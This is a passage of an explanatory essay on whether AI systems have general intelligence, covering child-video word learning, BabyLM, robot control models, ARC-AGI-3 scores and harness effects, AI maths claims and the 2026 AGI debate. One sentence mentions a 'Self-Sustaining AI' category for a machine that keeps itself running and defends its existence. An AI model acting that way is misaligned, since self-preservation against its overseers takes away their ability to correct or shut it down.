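The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four frames from the child's videos and having it pick the frame that matched the word. It chose correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the training data so that words no longer went with the right frames, the score fell to 26.7%. A model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web scored only slightly better than the child-trained one, at 66.7%. But on photographs of single objects against a white background, the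 child-trained model scored 34.7% and the web-trained one 99.4%.

This showed that a fairly simple method could learn some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, Vong and Lake (2025) then trained separate models for each child on about 500 hours of video from three children. Each child's recordings were enough for a model to learn which words went with which objects, although some worked better than others.

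*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used far more video, 2,441 hours from 48 children, or about seven months of one child's waking life. The best model scored 81.6% on photographs like those in the earlier test, but its image-processing part had already been trained on about 1.7 billion internet pictures. Models whose image-processing part was trained only on the children's videos did far worse, however much of the video they used.

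Much of what people say around a child doesn't help the child learn the names of things. Only about a tenth of the utterances seemed to refer to something visible in the matching frame. When Frank and colleagues trained their best model on just those examples, its score rose to 88.8%. A child who follows an adult's gaze may be able to pick out such moments herself, but in this study another AI model selected them for the model being trained.

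At age one, children know few of the test words, although they have had more hours of experience than the models got. They learn very quickly during their second year, while the models improve more gradually. Frank and colleagues suggest that children's memory, attention and understanding of other people may be improving at the same time.

Earlier models were also trained in a way unlike childhood, going through the same shuffled recordings hundreds of times. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) describes a model that goes through one child's recordings once, in order, while keeping a store of earlier examples to practise on. It came much closer than earlier methods of this kind to matching ordinary training.

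Much like Held and Hein's passive kittens, these models receive views determined by somebody else's movements. The kittens failed to learn to guide their own movements by sight, but the models learned some names. This counts against the strict causal claim that a learner must move to connect words with things. Movement may still matter, because a child wearing the camera decided where to look and what to pick up, and adults probably named many things because the child was holding them.

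### Learning grammar from a child's share of text

Grammar seems to depend less on the senses than the names of objects do, so a machine might be able to learn it from text alone. The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, tests whether a language model can learn from roughly as many words as a child encounters. Its two main contests allow 10 million or 100 million words, while commercial models learn from trillions. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added a contest covering English, Dutch and Chinese.

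A typical test uses pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed some of the best models and found that those trained on realistic amounts and kinds of text generally fell short of people. Making the text more like what children hear had mixed effects.

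Even these models had advantages that children lack. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that the rules let a model go through its text ten times, so a 100-million-word text can provide a billion words of practice. The text also often differs from what children hear. Bazin and colleagues estimate that only about 10% of the words used by one winning model came from speech addressed to children, and a later winner of the smaller contest used none.

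Smith and Gasser's advice to develop gradually has also had little success here. Giving models short or simple sentences first hasn't consistently helped. But sorting sentences by length is a very poor imitation of childhood, so the failure is weak evidence about whether children benefit from starting small.

We can't conclude that the models fall short because they have no bodies, since other differences between them and children could explain the gap. Children may be born with some knowledge of how languages work, as Noam Chomsky argued, or may just learn more efficiently. They also hold conversations, in which people respond to what they say. Children who can't see or can't walk still learn grammar, so neither sight nor walking is essential to it.

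### From web knowledge to movement

Knowing what a cup is called is different from picking one up, and Moravec's paradox suggests that picking it up will be harder for a machine. Engineers now try to make it easier with vision-language-action models, which use knowledge from the web to control a robot. An early one, Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023), worked roughly like this:

1. The engineers started with a network that had learned from web pages to answer questions about pictures.
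2. They collected demonstrations in which people had steered robots through simple tasks. Each recording combined an instruction, what the camera saw and how the robot moved.
3. They divided each part of a movement, such as how far the hand moves to the left, into 256 steps. A movement then became a short string of numbers, which the network could produce in the same way as words.
4. They trained the network on the demonstrations and on web data together, so that it learned to move without forgetting what it knew.
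5. The robot gave the network an instruction and a camera image, made the small movement that the network produced, took another image and repeated the process.

In Google DeepMind's own tests, RT-2 succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for an earlier model without the same knowledge from the web. When somebody asked for the extinct animal, the robot picked up a toy dinosaur, although no demonstration had taught it that dinosaurs are extinct. RT-2 could apply a familiar movement to an unfamiliar object, but it learned new kinds of movement only from demonstrations, not from the web.

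This evidence supports a limited causal claim. A robot can learn a lot from web data about what to pick up, but so far much less about how to move its arm. The knowledge of how to move came from bodies, because people had steered the robots. The evidence also confirms the practical claim, though rather trivially, since nothing can pick up a toy without some kind of body.

Homes are a harder test because no two are alike. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots using its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in. The model had learned from about 400 hours of demonstrations by mobile robots in about 100 homes, along with a lot of data from other robots and the web. The company found that the model did better in new homes when it had learned from more homes, as you would expect if it was learning something general about homes.

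The company ran those tests itself. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried an earlier model, π0, on a robot in their own laboratory. It often behaved sensibly with unfamiliar objects, but it was unreliable even at simple tasks and sometimes froze halfway through. Robot models are improving quickly, so these results only set a minimum for what robots can do. They do show that a machine can get some practical skill from other bodies' experience, without having a childhood.

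### LeCun and world models

LeCun thinks language models lack something more basic than demonstrations. He often points out that a ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher without much training, and that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while no robot learns either skill so easily. He attributes the difference to what people learn by watching the world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through her eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model.

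Most of the bytes in the estimate add very little, because consecutive moments of vision are nearly identical. LeCun answers that this repetition is useful because it makes the world predictable enough to learn from. But blind children grow up to be intelligent without any visual data, so large amounts of it can't be necessary for intelligence.

His proposed solution is a world model, a system that predicts what will happen next if an agent takes a particular action:

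next state = f(present state, action)

A robot with such a model can use it to plan before moving. To put a cup on a shelf, for example, it predicts the results of many possible movements, picks the one that should bring the cup closest to the shelf, makes that movement and then plans again. Newell and Simon described this kind of search, but the robot has learned the effects of its actions from experience instead of being given them.

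LeCun's former colleagues at Meta tested this approach in 2025 with a model called V-JEPA 2. They first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video to predict hidden parts of the footage. It predicted an abstract description of each part rather than every pixel, because details such as the exact movement of leaves are unpredictable and unimportant. They then trained it on less than 62 hours of robot recordings so that it could learn what a robot's actions do. With the model, robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data could pick up unfamiliar objects and put them elsewhere, with reported success rates of 65% to 80%.

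This is good evidence that a system can learn much of what it needs by watching, with only a little experience of action. It supports LeCun's view that predicting the world is useful, but weakens the claim that a learner needs a body from the beginning. However, picking up an object and moving it is much simpler than clearing a table.

Other methods have worked better than LeCun's examples suggest, and this is the best evidence against his pessimism about them. RT-2 and π0.5 handled some unfamiliar situations without planning through a separate world model. Waymo's cars carry passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. LeCun can fairly reply that Waymo needed many millions of miles of driving and detailed maps, while a teenager needs about 20 hours. But the teenager, like the adult who learns a new dance in an hour, has years of earlier practice. Her 20 hours show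 how useful that experience is, but not whether a machine could get the same benefit from video or simulation, or would need a body of its own.

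## Can machines find their own goals and go beyond what they were taught?

RT-2 needed an instruction before it moved, and it needed demonstrations before it could make a new kind of movement. People often work out what to aim for in an unfamiliar situation without being told, and they sometimes come up with something nobody taught them. By 2026, machines had done some of both, but mostly where someone else had decided what counted as success.

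### A game without instructions

Chollet's original puzzles came with a few solved examples, so the solver knew what kind of answer to give. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, presents a test without that help. Each task is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, and can sometimes undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions on what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out how the game works, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it.

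The designers avoided words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The foundation says that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each one finished it.

A player who tries everything will eventually stumble on a solution, so the score depends on the number of actions. In the version of the formula in *Schema* (2026), each completed level earns

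min(1.15, (human actions ÷ machine actions)²)

where "human actions" is roughly the median for people who completed the level. A machine that takes twice as many actions as a person earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, weighted from 1 to 5. A machine matches people on the first, takes twice as many actions on the second and third, and never finishes the fourth. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 15%. Only moves in the game count, so a machine can think for as long as it likes before each one.

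When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored lower, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for that model in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different scores for Astra in September, depending on the harness, the program that connects a model to the test.

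| Month in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score on private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even a machine that solved the games would need far more exploration than a person. A run cost more than $300 a game, while the human players received about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they finished.

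### What the harness changes

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the official harness had handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the same model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

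ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses the developer's own summarising method. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That is 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness.

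After OpenAI published its July figures, ARC Prize replied that official scores exclude providers' special settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. That is a good reason to compare March's 0.50% with 62.7% rather than 99.9%. For a comparison with people, though, the adapter seems fairer, because the human players kept their memories between moves.

Other developers soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists three models from November 2026 with scores above 97%: GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These are probably adapter scores, since the same list has the original GPT-6 at 99.95%.

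A perfect score is also higher than most people would get. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, because many did not finish every level.

### Were the games new to the machines?

*ARC-AGI-3* suggests that developers beat the earlier puzzles partly by training models on huge numbers of similar ones. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle, correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the testers had never told it which colours the numbers stood for. The new test's private games were deliberately made different from the public ones, so a model can't succeed just by memorising the public games. But developers could still have trained it on many other games of the same general kind.

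The Decoder described some evidence that Opus 5 had been trained on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. Guanghan Ning keeps a private collection of puzzle games called Witness, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game, built from common elements, before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern fitted training on similar games, but Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that it didn't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Neither had access to Anthropic's training data, and the comparison came before Astra.

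Practice of this kind would make the result less impressive but not worthless, since many of the human testers had presumably played video games too. The public games are a weaker test. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) reports that blind or repetitive moves can get through all 25 of them. This is hard to reconcile with the foundation's check, which was meant to reject levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 attempts. The foundation also says that scores on the public games do not measure progress.

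How Astra played matters as much as its score. It kept compact notes on where objects were, what each control did and which steps to take next. One note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player faced west and carried nothing. Marcus (2026), who had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, welcomed this in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. But he said nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and he expected trouble with open-ended tasks.

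The notes are also relevant to the old objection to the General Problem Solver, that people had framed every problem before the program started. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 fixed the grid and the keys, but Astra had to discover these parts of the problem space: what the keys did (the operators), which features of the screen mattered (the states) and what would count as a solution (the goal test). A machine can now do this framing itself, at least for small games with fixed rules.

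### Inferring a goal and having one

*ARC-AGI-3* lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, and says that the player must decide what to aim for from its own intrinsic drive and from cues in the game. The models did have to work out from the game what counted as winning. But it is doubtful that they needed an intrinsic drive to try to win, because the instructions to every model included the sentence "Your goal is to win."

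The test rewards recognising a goal rather than setting one. A child who ignores the exit and spends twenty minutes arranging the coloured blocks in a pattern she likes has set herself a goal, but she scores zero. To score well, she would have to guess what the designer wanted and do it, which is closer to what a new employee does when she works out what her manager means by "sort out the accounts".

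*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) calls the two abilities constrained agency and autonomous agency, and requires both for general intelligence. Constrained agency is the ability to choose actions that meet a given objective. Autonomous agency is the ability to create, change or drop one's own objectives, using what one has learned. Astra's games are evidence of constrained agency, including the difficult case where the objective is given only as "win".

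But the people who set the human baseline were in the same position. ARC Prize paid them to come to a testing centre and paid them more for each game they completed. Their scores don't show that they could find their own goals either, though we know from the rest of their lives that they can. A fair test of a machine would have to leave it in an environment with no designated way to win, then judge whether what it chose to do was worth doing. The judging is the hard part. A curiosity algorithm will choose things to do in such an environment, but they may be as worthless as memorising a telephone directory.

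The practical objection from motives was that a machine must be able to decide what to work on. Inferring an unstated goal answers part of that objection, probably the part that matters most to an employer. It doesn't answer the constitutive objection, because anyone who thinks goals must matter to the agent will say that winning didn't matter to Astra.

### Transmission and truth

Gopnik, who explains childhood as a time to explore, makes a different complaint about language models. She and her colleagues argue that they pass on what people have already found out and do not find out anything new. Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik set out the argument in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023). It goes roughly like this:

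1. Cultures need imitation, which spreads existing knowledge, and innovation, which produces new knowledge.
2. Innovation requires a learner to seek the truth, by forming ideas about how the world works and testing them against it.
3. Language models learn to reproduce patterns in what people have written, and don't test anything against the world.
4. So they are good at imitation and will be poor at innovation.

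To test this, the researchers asked children aged three to seven, adults and several language models about everyday objects. In one problem, somebody has to draw a circle without a compass and can use a ruler, a teapot or a stove. Most people associate a ruler with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace.

| | Which object goes with the usual tool? | Which object would do the job? |
|---|---|---|
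| Children | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 84% | 95% |
| Language models, worst to best | 59% to 83% | 8% to 75% |

The models did nearly as well as people at choosing the object that belongs with the usual tool, but much worse at finding a new use for an object. The worst model scored 8%, while guessing among three objects would give about 33%. It therefore favoured a wrong answer, presumably because "compass" and "ruler" often occur together in text.

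These results describe the models of 2023. Even then, the best model was only ten points behind the children. A retest with the same questions would prove little now, since the paper and its examples have been on the internet for three years. The test also requires only a fairly mild form of innovation, because the researchers had already put the teapot on the list. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come closer to what Gopnik has in mind, because to win, a model has to guess what a key does, press it and revise the guess if it was wrong.

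Henry Farrell, Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans made a broader version of the case in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025. They compare large models to writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered, and they think it is a mistake to treat the models as individual minds that may soon rival ours. A market price, for example, sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know but leaves out most of the detail. A large model does something similar with an enormous amount of text and pictures. The important questions are then social ones, such as who gains from the technology, who loses, and whether it will make what people write and think more alike.

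The term "cultural technology" accurately describes much of what people use language models for, but it is less clear that it rules out a model making discoveries. A university is also a social institution for passing on knowledge, and its members still make discoveries. Whether a model can too should be judged by what it produces.

### Going past the human record

Some machines learn without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules. Within hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program, and in a later match of 1,000 games it won 155 and lost 6. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess ideas and showed them to four grandmasters, who then got better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in similar positions.

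The rules of chess determine exactly who has won, so AlphaZero could test every strategy it tried. Similarly, after a language model has learned from text, developers now have it practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward it when it is right. The third step of Gopnik's argument is therefore out of date for these models, at least in subjects such as mathematics and programming.

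Mathematics also allows a clear test of innovation, because a correct proof can't have been copied if the problem really was open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems from the list left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks them, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. Finding them was useful, and it was also what Gopnik and her colleagues would have predicted. Three months later the mathematician Terence Tao described another of the problems, number 728, as solved more or less autonomously by AI, though people then found similar results by similar methods in earlier papers.

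The claims have since become much bigger. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s. The conjecture is that in any network of points joined by lines, if removing any one line would leave the network connected, then some set of loops together uses every line exactly twice. In September 2026 OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that an unreleased model produced this proof and that Astra only helped to formalise and check it. On 10 September the proof still awaited independent scrutiny.

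In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with a post called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The company warned that results without such a proof could contain errors. In November, thezvi mentioned in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* a claimed Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, which he had not yet looked into.

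A Lean proof removes most doubt about the reasoning, but experts still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, and that nobody had already proved it. Doing this for hundreds of papers would take a long time. Still, if even a few of these proofs are both correct and new, the claim that language models can't innovate is false.

Gopnik could retreat to the narrower claim that a model might be very good at mathematics and poor at finding out how the physical world works, since mathematicians posed nearly all of the famous problems and a proof needs no experiments. *ARC-AGI-3* makes the related claim that models reason well where they already know enough about a subject and a computer can check the answers exactly, while human reasoning isn't bound by knowledge in this way. This was a fair summary of models in spring 2026, but it is too generous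 to people, since Franklin's men could reason perfectly well and still starved in the Arctic because they didn't know enough about it.

### Research without an answer key

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. A scientist has to decide which experiments are worth running, whether a result is interesting and when the evidence is good enough. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions from two papers that people had written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

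Two papers are a very small sample, authors may be hard to please when a machine redoes their work, and the models were older than Astra. But the pattern fits the rest of the evidence. The agents could carry out a plan but fell short on the judgement that no computer could check for them. This is the skill Bruiger called finding a problem worth solving, or at least a similar one. Researchers usually learn it by working for years beside someone who has it, which suggests that the written record may not contain enough of it.

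### Machines that learn from one another

If people owe much of their intelligence to learning from others, it matters whether machines can learn that way too, instead of only from a fixed body of text. Avishkar Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind reported an early success in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023). Their agents moved around simulated landscapes and earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. The agents didn't know the order, but sometimes they could follow an expert that did.

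The researchers made the expert disappear partway through, so an agent did best if it remembered the route and continued alone. They also kept changing the landscapes. The trained agents could follow an expert through a landscape they had never seen and repeat the route after the expert had gone. They could do this even when the expert was a human player, although they had trained without human data.

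So copying can emerge from reward alone, if there is something worth copying. Cumulative culture also requires each generation to add something. Jonathan Cook and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024). Agents in each generation could watch the previous one at first, but got less and less help and had to explore for themselves. Over several generations, they did better than agents with the same total experience in a single lifetime. The tasks were simple, such as remembering a sequence, but the result is what Boyd and colleagues would expect when learners combine copying with their own discoveries.

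Copying without such a check can make models worse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on text written by an earlier version of itself, repeating this for several generations. Rare facts and expressions disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Developers avoid this by keeping human text in the training data and discarding bad machine-written text. Where a computer can check answers, they can train each new generation of models on only the correct answers from the last.

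Current models can also pass on knowledge in plain language. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) describes agents that wrote manuals for the games they had played. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a fairly cheap model, scored 37.33 on the public games by itself and 96.42 after reading manuals written by GPT-5.6. With the manuals, it also wrote about a third as much text per game, according to Agno, the software company behind the experiment.

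The company was testing its own product, and the manuals covered the same games that the smaller model then played. A person given a walkthrough would also improve a lot. As with the bumblebees and chimpanzees that learned from a trained companion, the knowledge was passed on only once. Cumulative culture would require later models to keep improving the manual.

### Learning during use

Language models do most of their lasting learning before anyone uses them, whereas a child who learns a game remembers it and may use what she learned in a different game. Thomas points out that the mistakes a model makes while people are using it typically don't change its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. By Thomas's definition, learning must change the learner in a lasting way, so a model that only answers questions isn't learning.

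That is too strict for what happened in ARC-AGI-3. Astra began each game without knowing its rules and by the end could apply them efficiently, which most people would call learning. It kept what it learned in its notes and stored reasoning, not in its parameters, which is why the harness made so much difference. When its reasoning was deleted after every move, GPT-5.6 Sol could hardly learn anything new, even though its training was the same.

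One of two ways to make such learning last is to change the parameters during use. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes systems that train themselves on the few examples in a single puzzle before answering it, and finds that they can beat models that did all their learning in advance. Such training has so far worked best on small, self-contained tasks, and a network that keeps changing its parameters may lose older skills as it gains new ones.

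The other way is to write things down, as Agno's agents did. Notes are easy to copy and correct, and one model's notes can help a different model. But they hold only what the model can put into words. Just as a piano student who takes notes on her lessons still has to practise, a model that reads a manual does not necessarily gain its author's skill.

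## Do current systems already have general intelligence?

In 2026, people looking at much the same models disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived. They disagreed partly about what a system's behaviour can show about its intelligence, but mostly about the definition. For example, some definitions require lasting memory, so whether Astra's notes count as learning affects whether it qualifies. Other definitions ignore how a system gets its results.

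### The case from behaviour

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment called *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. Its authors, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego, answered yes. They start from a common definition of AGI, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. Their argument goes roughly like this:

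1. We judge that other people have general intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
2. We should judge machines by the same kind of evidence, and demand no more of them than of people.
3. Current language models provide more of this evidence than we usually require from a person.
4. Therefore they have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, described in Erika Johnson's article for the university: adequate conversation; expert work, such as gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They think the best models have reached the first two tiers and that hardly any people reach the third. In one version of Turing's test, reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people.

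In the second step, Chen and colleagues answer several weak objections. For instance, a model that sometimes makes up facts can still be intelligent, because people have false memories too. But they also dismiss the objection that models need far more data than children do. They say a chess master who took ten years to learn is just as good as one who took a single year. That is true of skill at chess, but Chollet would say the faster learner is more intelligent. They have chosen a different definition of intelligence from his without refuting it.

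### Bodies and goals

Chen and colleagues answer the objection about bodies with two examples. They argue that we would call an alien intelligent even if it only ever talked to us by radio, and that communicating almost entirely through text and synthetic speech did not make the physicist Stephen Hawking less intelligent.

Hawking could move normally until his early twenties, so his case shows that an intelligent person need not be able to move much, but not that he could have become intelligent without moving. The children with spinal muscular atrophy who never walked are better evidence for that. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out that serious critics don't demand a human body. As he understands them, they think general intelligence requires adapting to feedback from an environment, which Hawking could do. A language model that runs a program, reads the error message and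 fixes the mistake also adapts to feedback, so the requirement doesn't exclude the best models.

Another commenter, Daniel Story, found a more serious problem. Chen and colleagues define AGI by comparison with people, but they say that counting the human ability to control movement is anthropocentric bias. If controlling movement is a cognitive task, the alien on the radio may be intelligent and still lack AGI by their definition. They could answer that movement is one of the few exceptions that "almost all" allows. That answer is consistent, but they would then have to explain which exceptions are small enough to ignore.

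They concede that present models don't form independent goals or start work unprompted, but deny that intelligence requires this. Their example is the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers only when asked. The oracle illustrates intelligence without autonomy, but it falls short of doing almost everything a human mind can do, because deciding what to ask is also a mental task, and often harder than answering.

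### What can behaviour show?

Other critics deny that the same behaviour is equally good evidence of intelligence in people and machines. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argued that we don't fully understand how human minds work, but we do know that language models work by predicting text. According to Vannacci, this explains their behaviour without appealing to intelligence, so only behaviour that a machine's known mechanism couldn't fully explain would establish AGI.

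If having a mechanical explanation ruled out intelligence, no machine could be intelligent, because everything a machine does has one. But if neuroscientists explained everything that brains do, we wouldn't conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) also argues that calling models "just next-token predictors" doesn't settle the matter without further justification. We can know that a model predicts the next word without knowing how it works out which word to predict.

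The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better case on Daily Nous. A glance is usually enough to tell that fruit in a grocery store is real, but it wouldn't be if you knew that many people had spent a long time making convincing fakes. Similarly, a person's good answers are strong evidence of intelligence partly because we know she has an ordinary brain and isn't getting help from a phone.

Maudlin also argued that a large enough table of prepared answers could pass any written test without being intelligent. He added that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being impossibly large. This second claim holds only if language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. His fruit example is a good reason to test models on unfamiliar problems, but not a reason to ignore their behaviour.

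The table is also less of a problem for Chen and colleagues than it seems. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces their argument to functionalism, roughly the view that a mental state is defined by the job it does. A functionalist can consider how a system gets from question to answer, and so can deny that the table thinks.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus, uses behavioural evidence to argue against the claim that current systems already have general intelligence. It describes a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models tended to answer confidently. This weakens the comparison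 between models' made-up facts and people's false memories, because people often know when they are unsure.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that small changes to a test can mislead models, and that what models write sometimes doesn't match what they do. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes models that beat people at advanced mathematics but fail at problems for young children. If successes count as evidence for intelligence, these failures must count as evidence against it. They are good evidence that the models' abilities are uneven in ways that people's are not, but weaker evidence that the models lack general intelligence.

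### Claims about Astra

In September 2026, after the release of Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of the AGI era and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." That spring, in Big Technology's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he had still spoken of AGI as being in the future.

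As the AGI Society pointed out, neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman knows why these matter, since in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* he praised Turing for replacing an undefined question about intelligence with a well-defined test. Both men's opinions are also weak evidence because they lead companies that profit when people believe such claims.

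The society compared Astra with tests proposed since 1950. It found that no test is generally accepted, and that nobody had tried Astra on some of them. For example, it had evidence only from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something that its designers can't account for. The results OpenAI reported for Astra ranged from 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of practical computer work.

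The society also warned against crediting Astra with what other models have done, such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Generality is a property of a single system, so a company that owns a chess program and a self-driving car doesn't have a machine that can both play chess and drive.

### Scoring machines against an educated adult

Psychologists have studied general intelligence for over a century, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that AI researchers have largely ignored their work. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues are an exception. Their paper *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult.

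"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to many kinds of mental test. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got 9 for general knowledge, 10 for reading and writing, 10 for mathematics, 7 for reasoning about new problems, 4 for working memory, 0 for storing long-term memories, 4 for retrieving them, 4 for vision, 6 for hearing and 3 for speed.

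Puzzles like Chollet's belong under reasoning, where GPT-5 lost only three points. If Astra reasoned perfectly and otherwise matched GPT-5's scores, it would get 60. Solving these puzzles can therefore be very important by Chollet's definition but make little difference by this one.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skill because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors or limbs. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version of the psychological theory lists 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks's group dropped six physical or sensory ones. The group doesn't apply the principle very consistently, since a system can earn three points for a natural-sounding voice.

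Motivation counts for almost nothing in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. A system can get one point for planning, but somebody else supplies the goal. They use a separate category, "Self-Sustaining AI", for a machine that can keep itself running indefinitely and defend its existence. Social cognition is worth two points, for understanding what other people think, and contributes a little to other parts of the score. One question is about Mary, who takes a can of crisps to the till without knowing that the crisps are mouldy. GPT-5 got both points, but the definition doesn't test whether a system can cooperate or negotiate.

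Learning over time matters much more. To earn the ten points for long-term memory storage, a system must remember, for example, a film someone showed it last weekend. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and warn that a system could score 90 overall and still be badly impaired, so they recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total.

The total score is also a poor test of whether somebody is intelligent. A professor who has been blind from birth would lose most of the points for vision and some of those for working memory, but nobody would doubt her general intelligence. Chen and colleagues could fairly object that the score holds machines to a standard we don't apply to people. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they are asking whether a machine matches the full range of an educated adult's abilities, so a machine that can't see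 would not qualify.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

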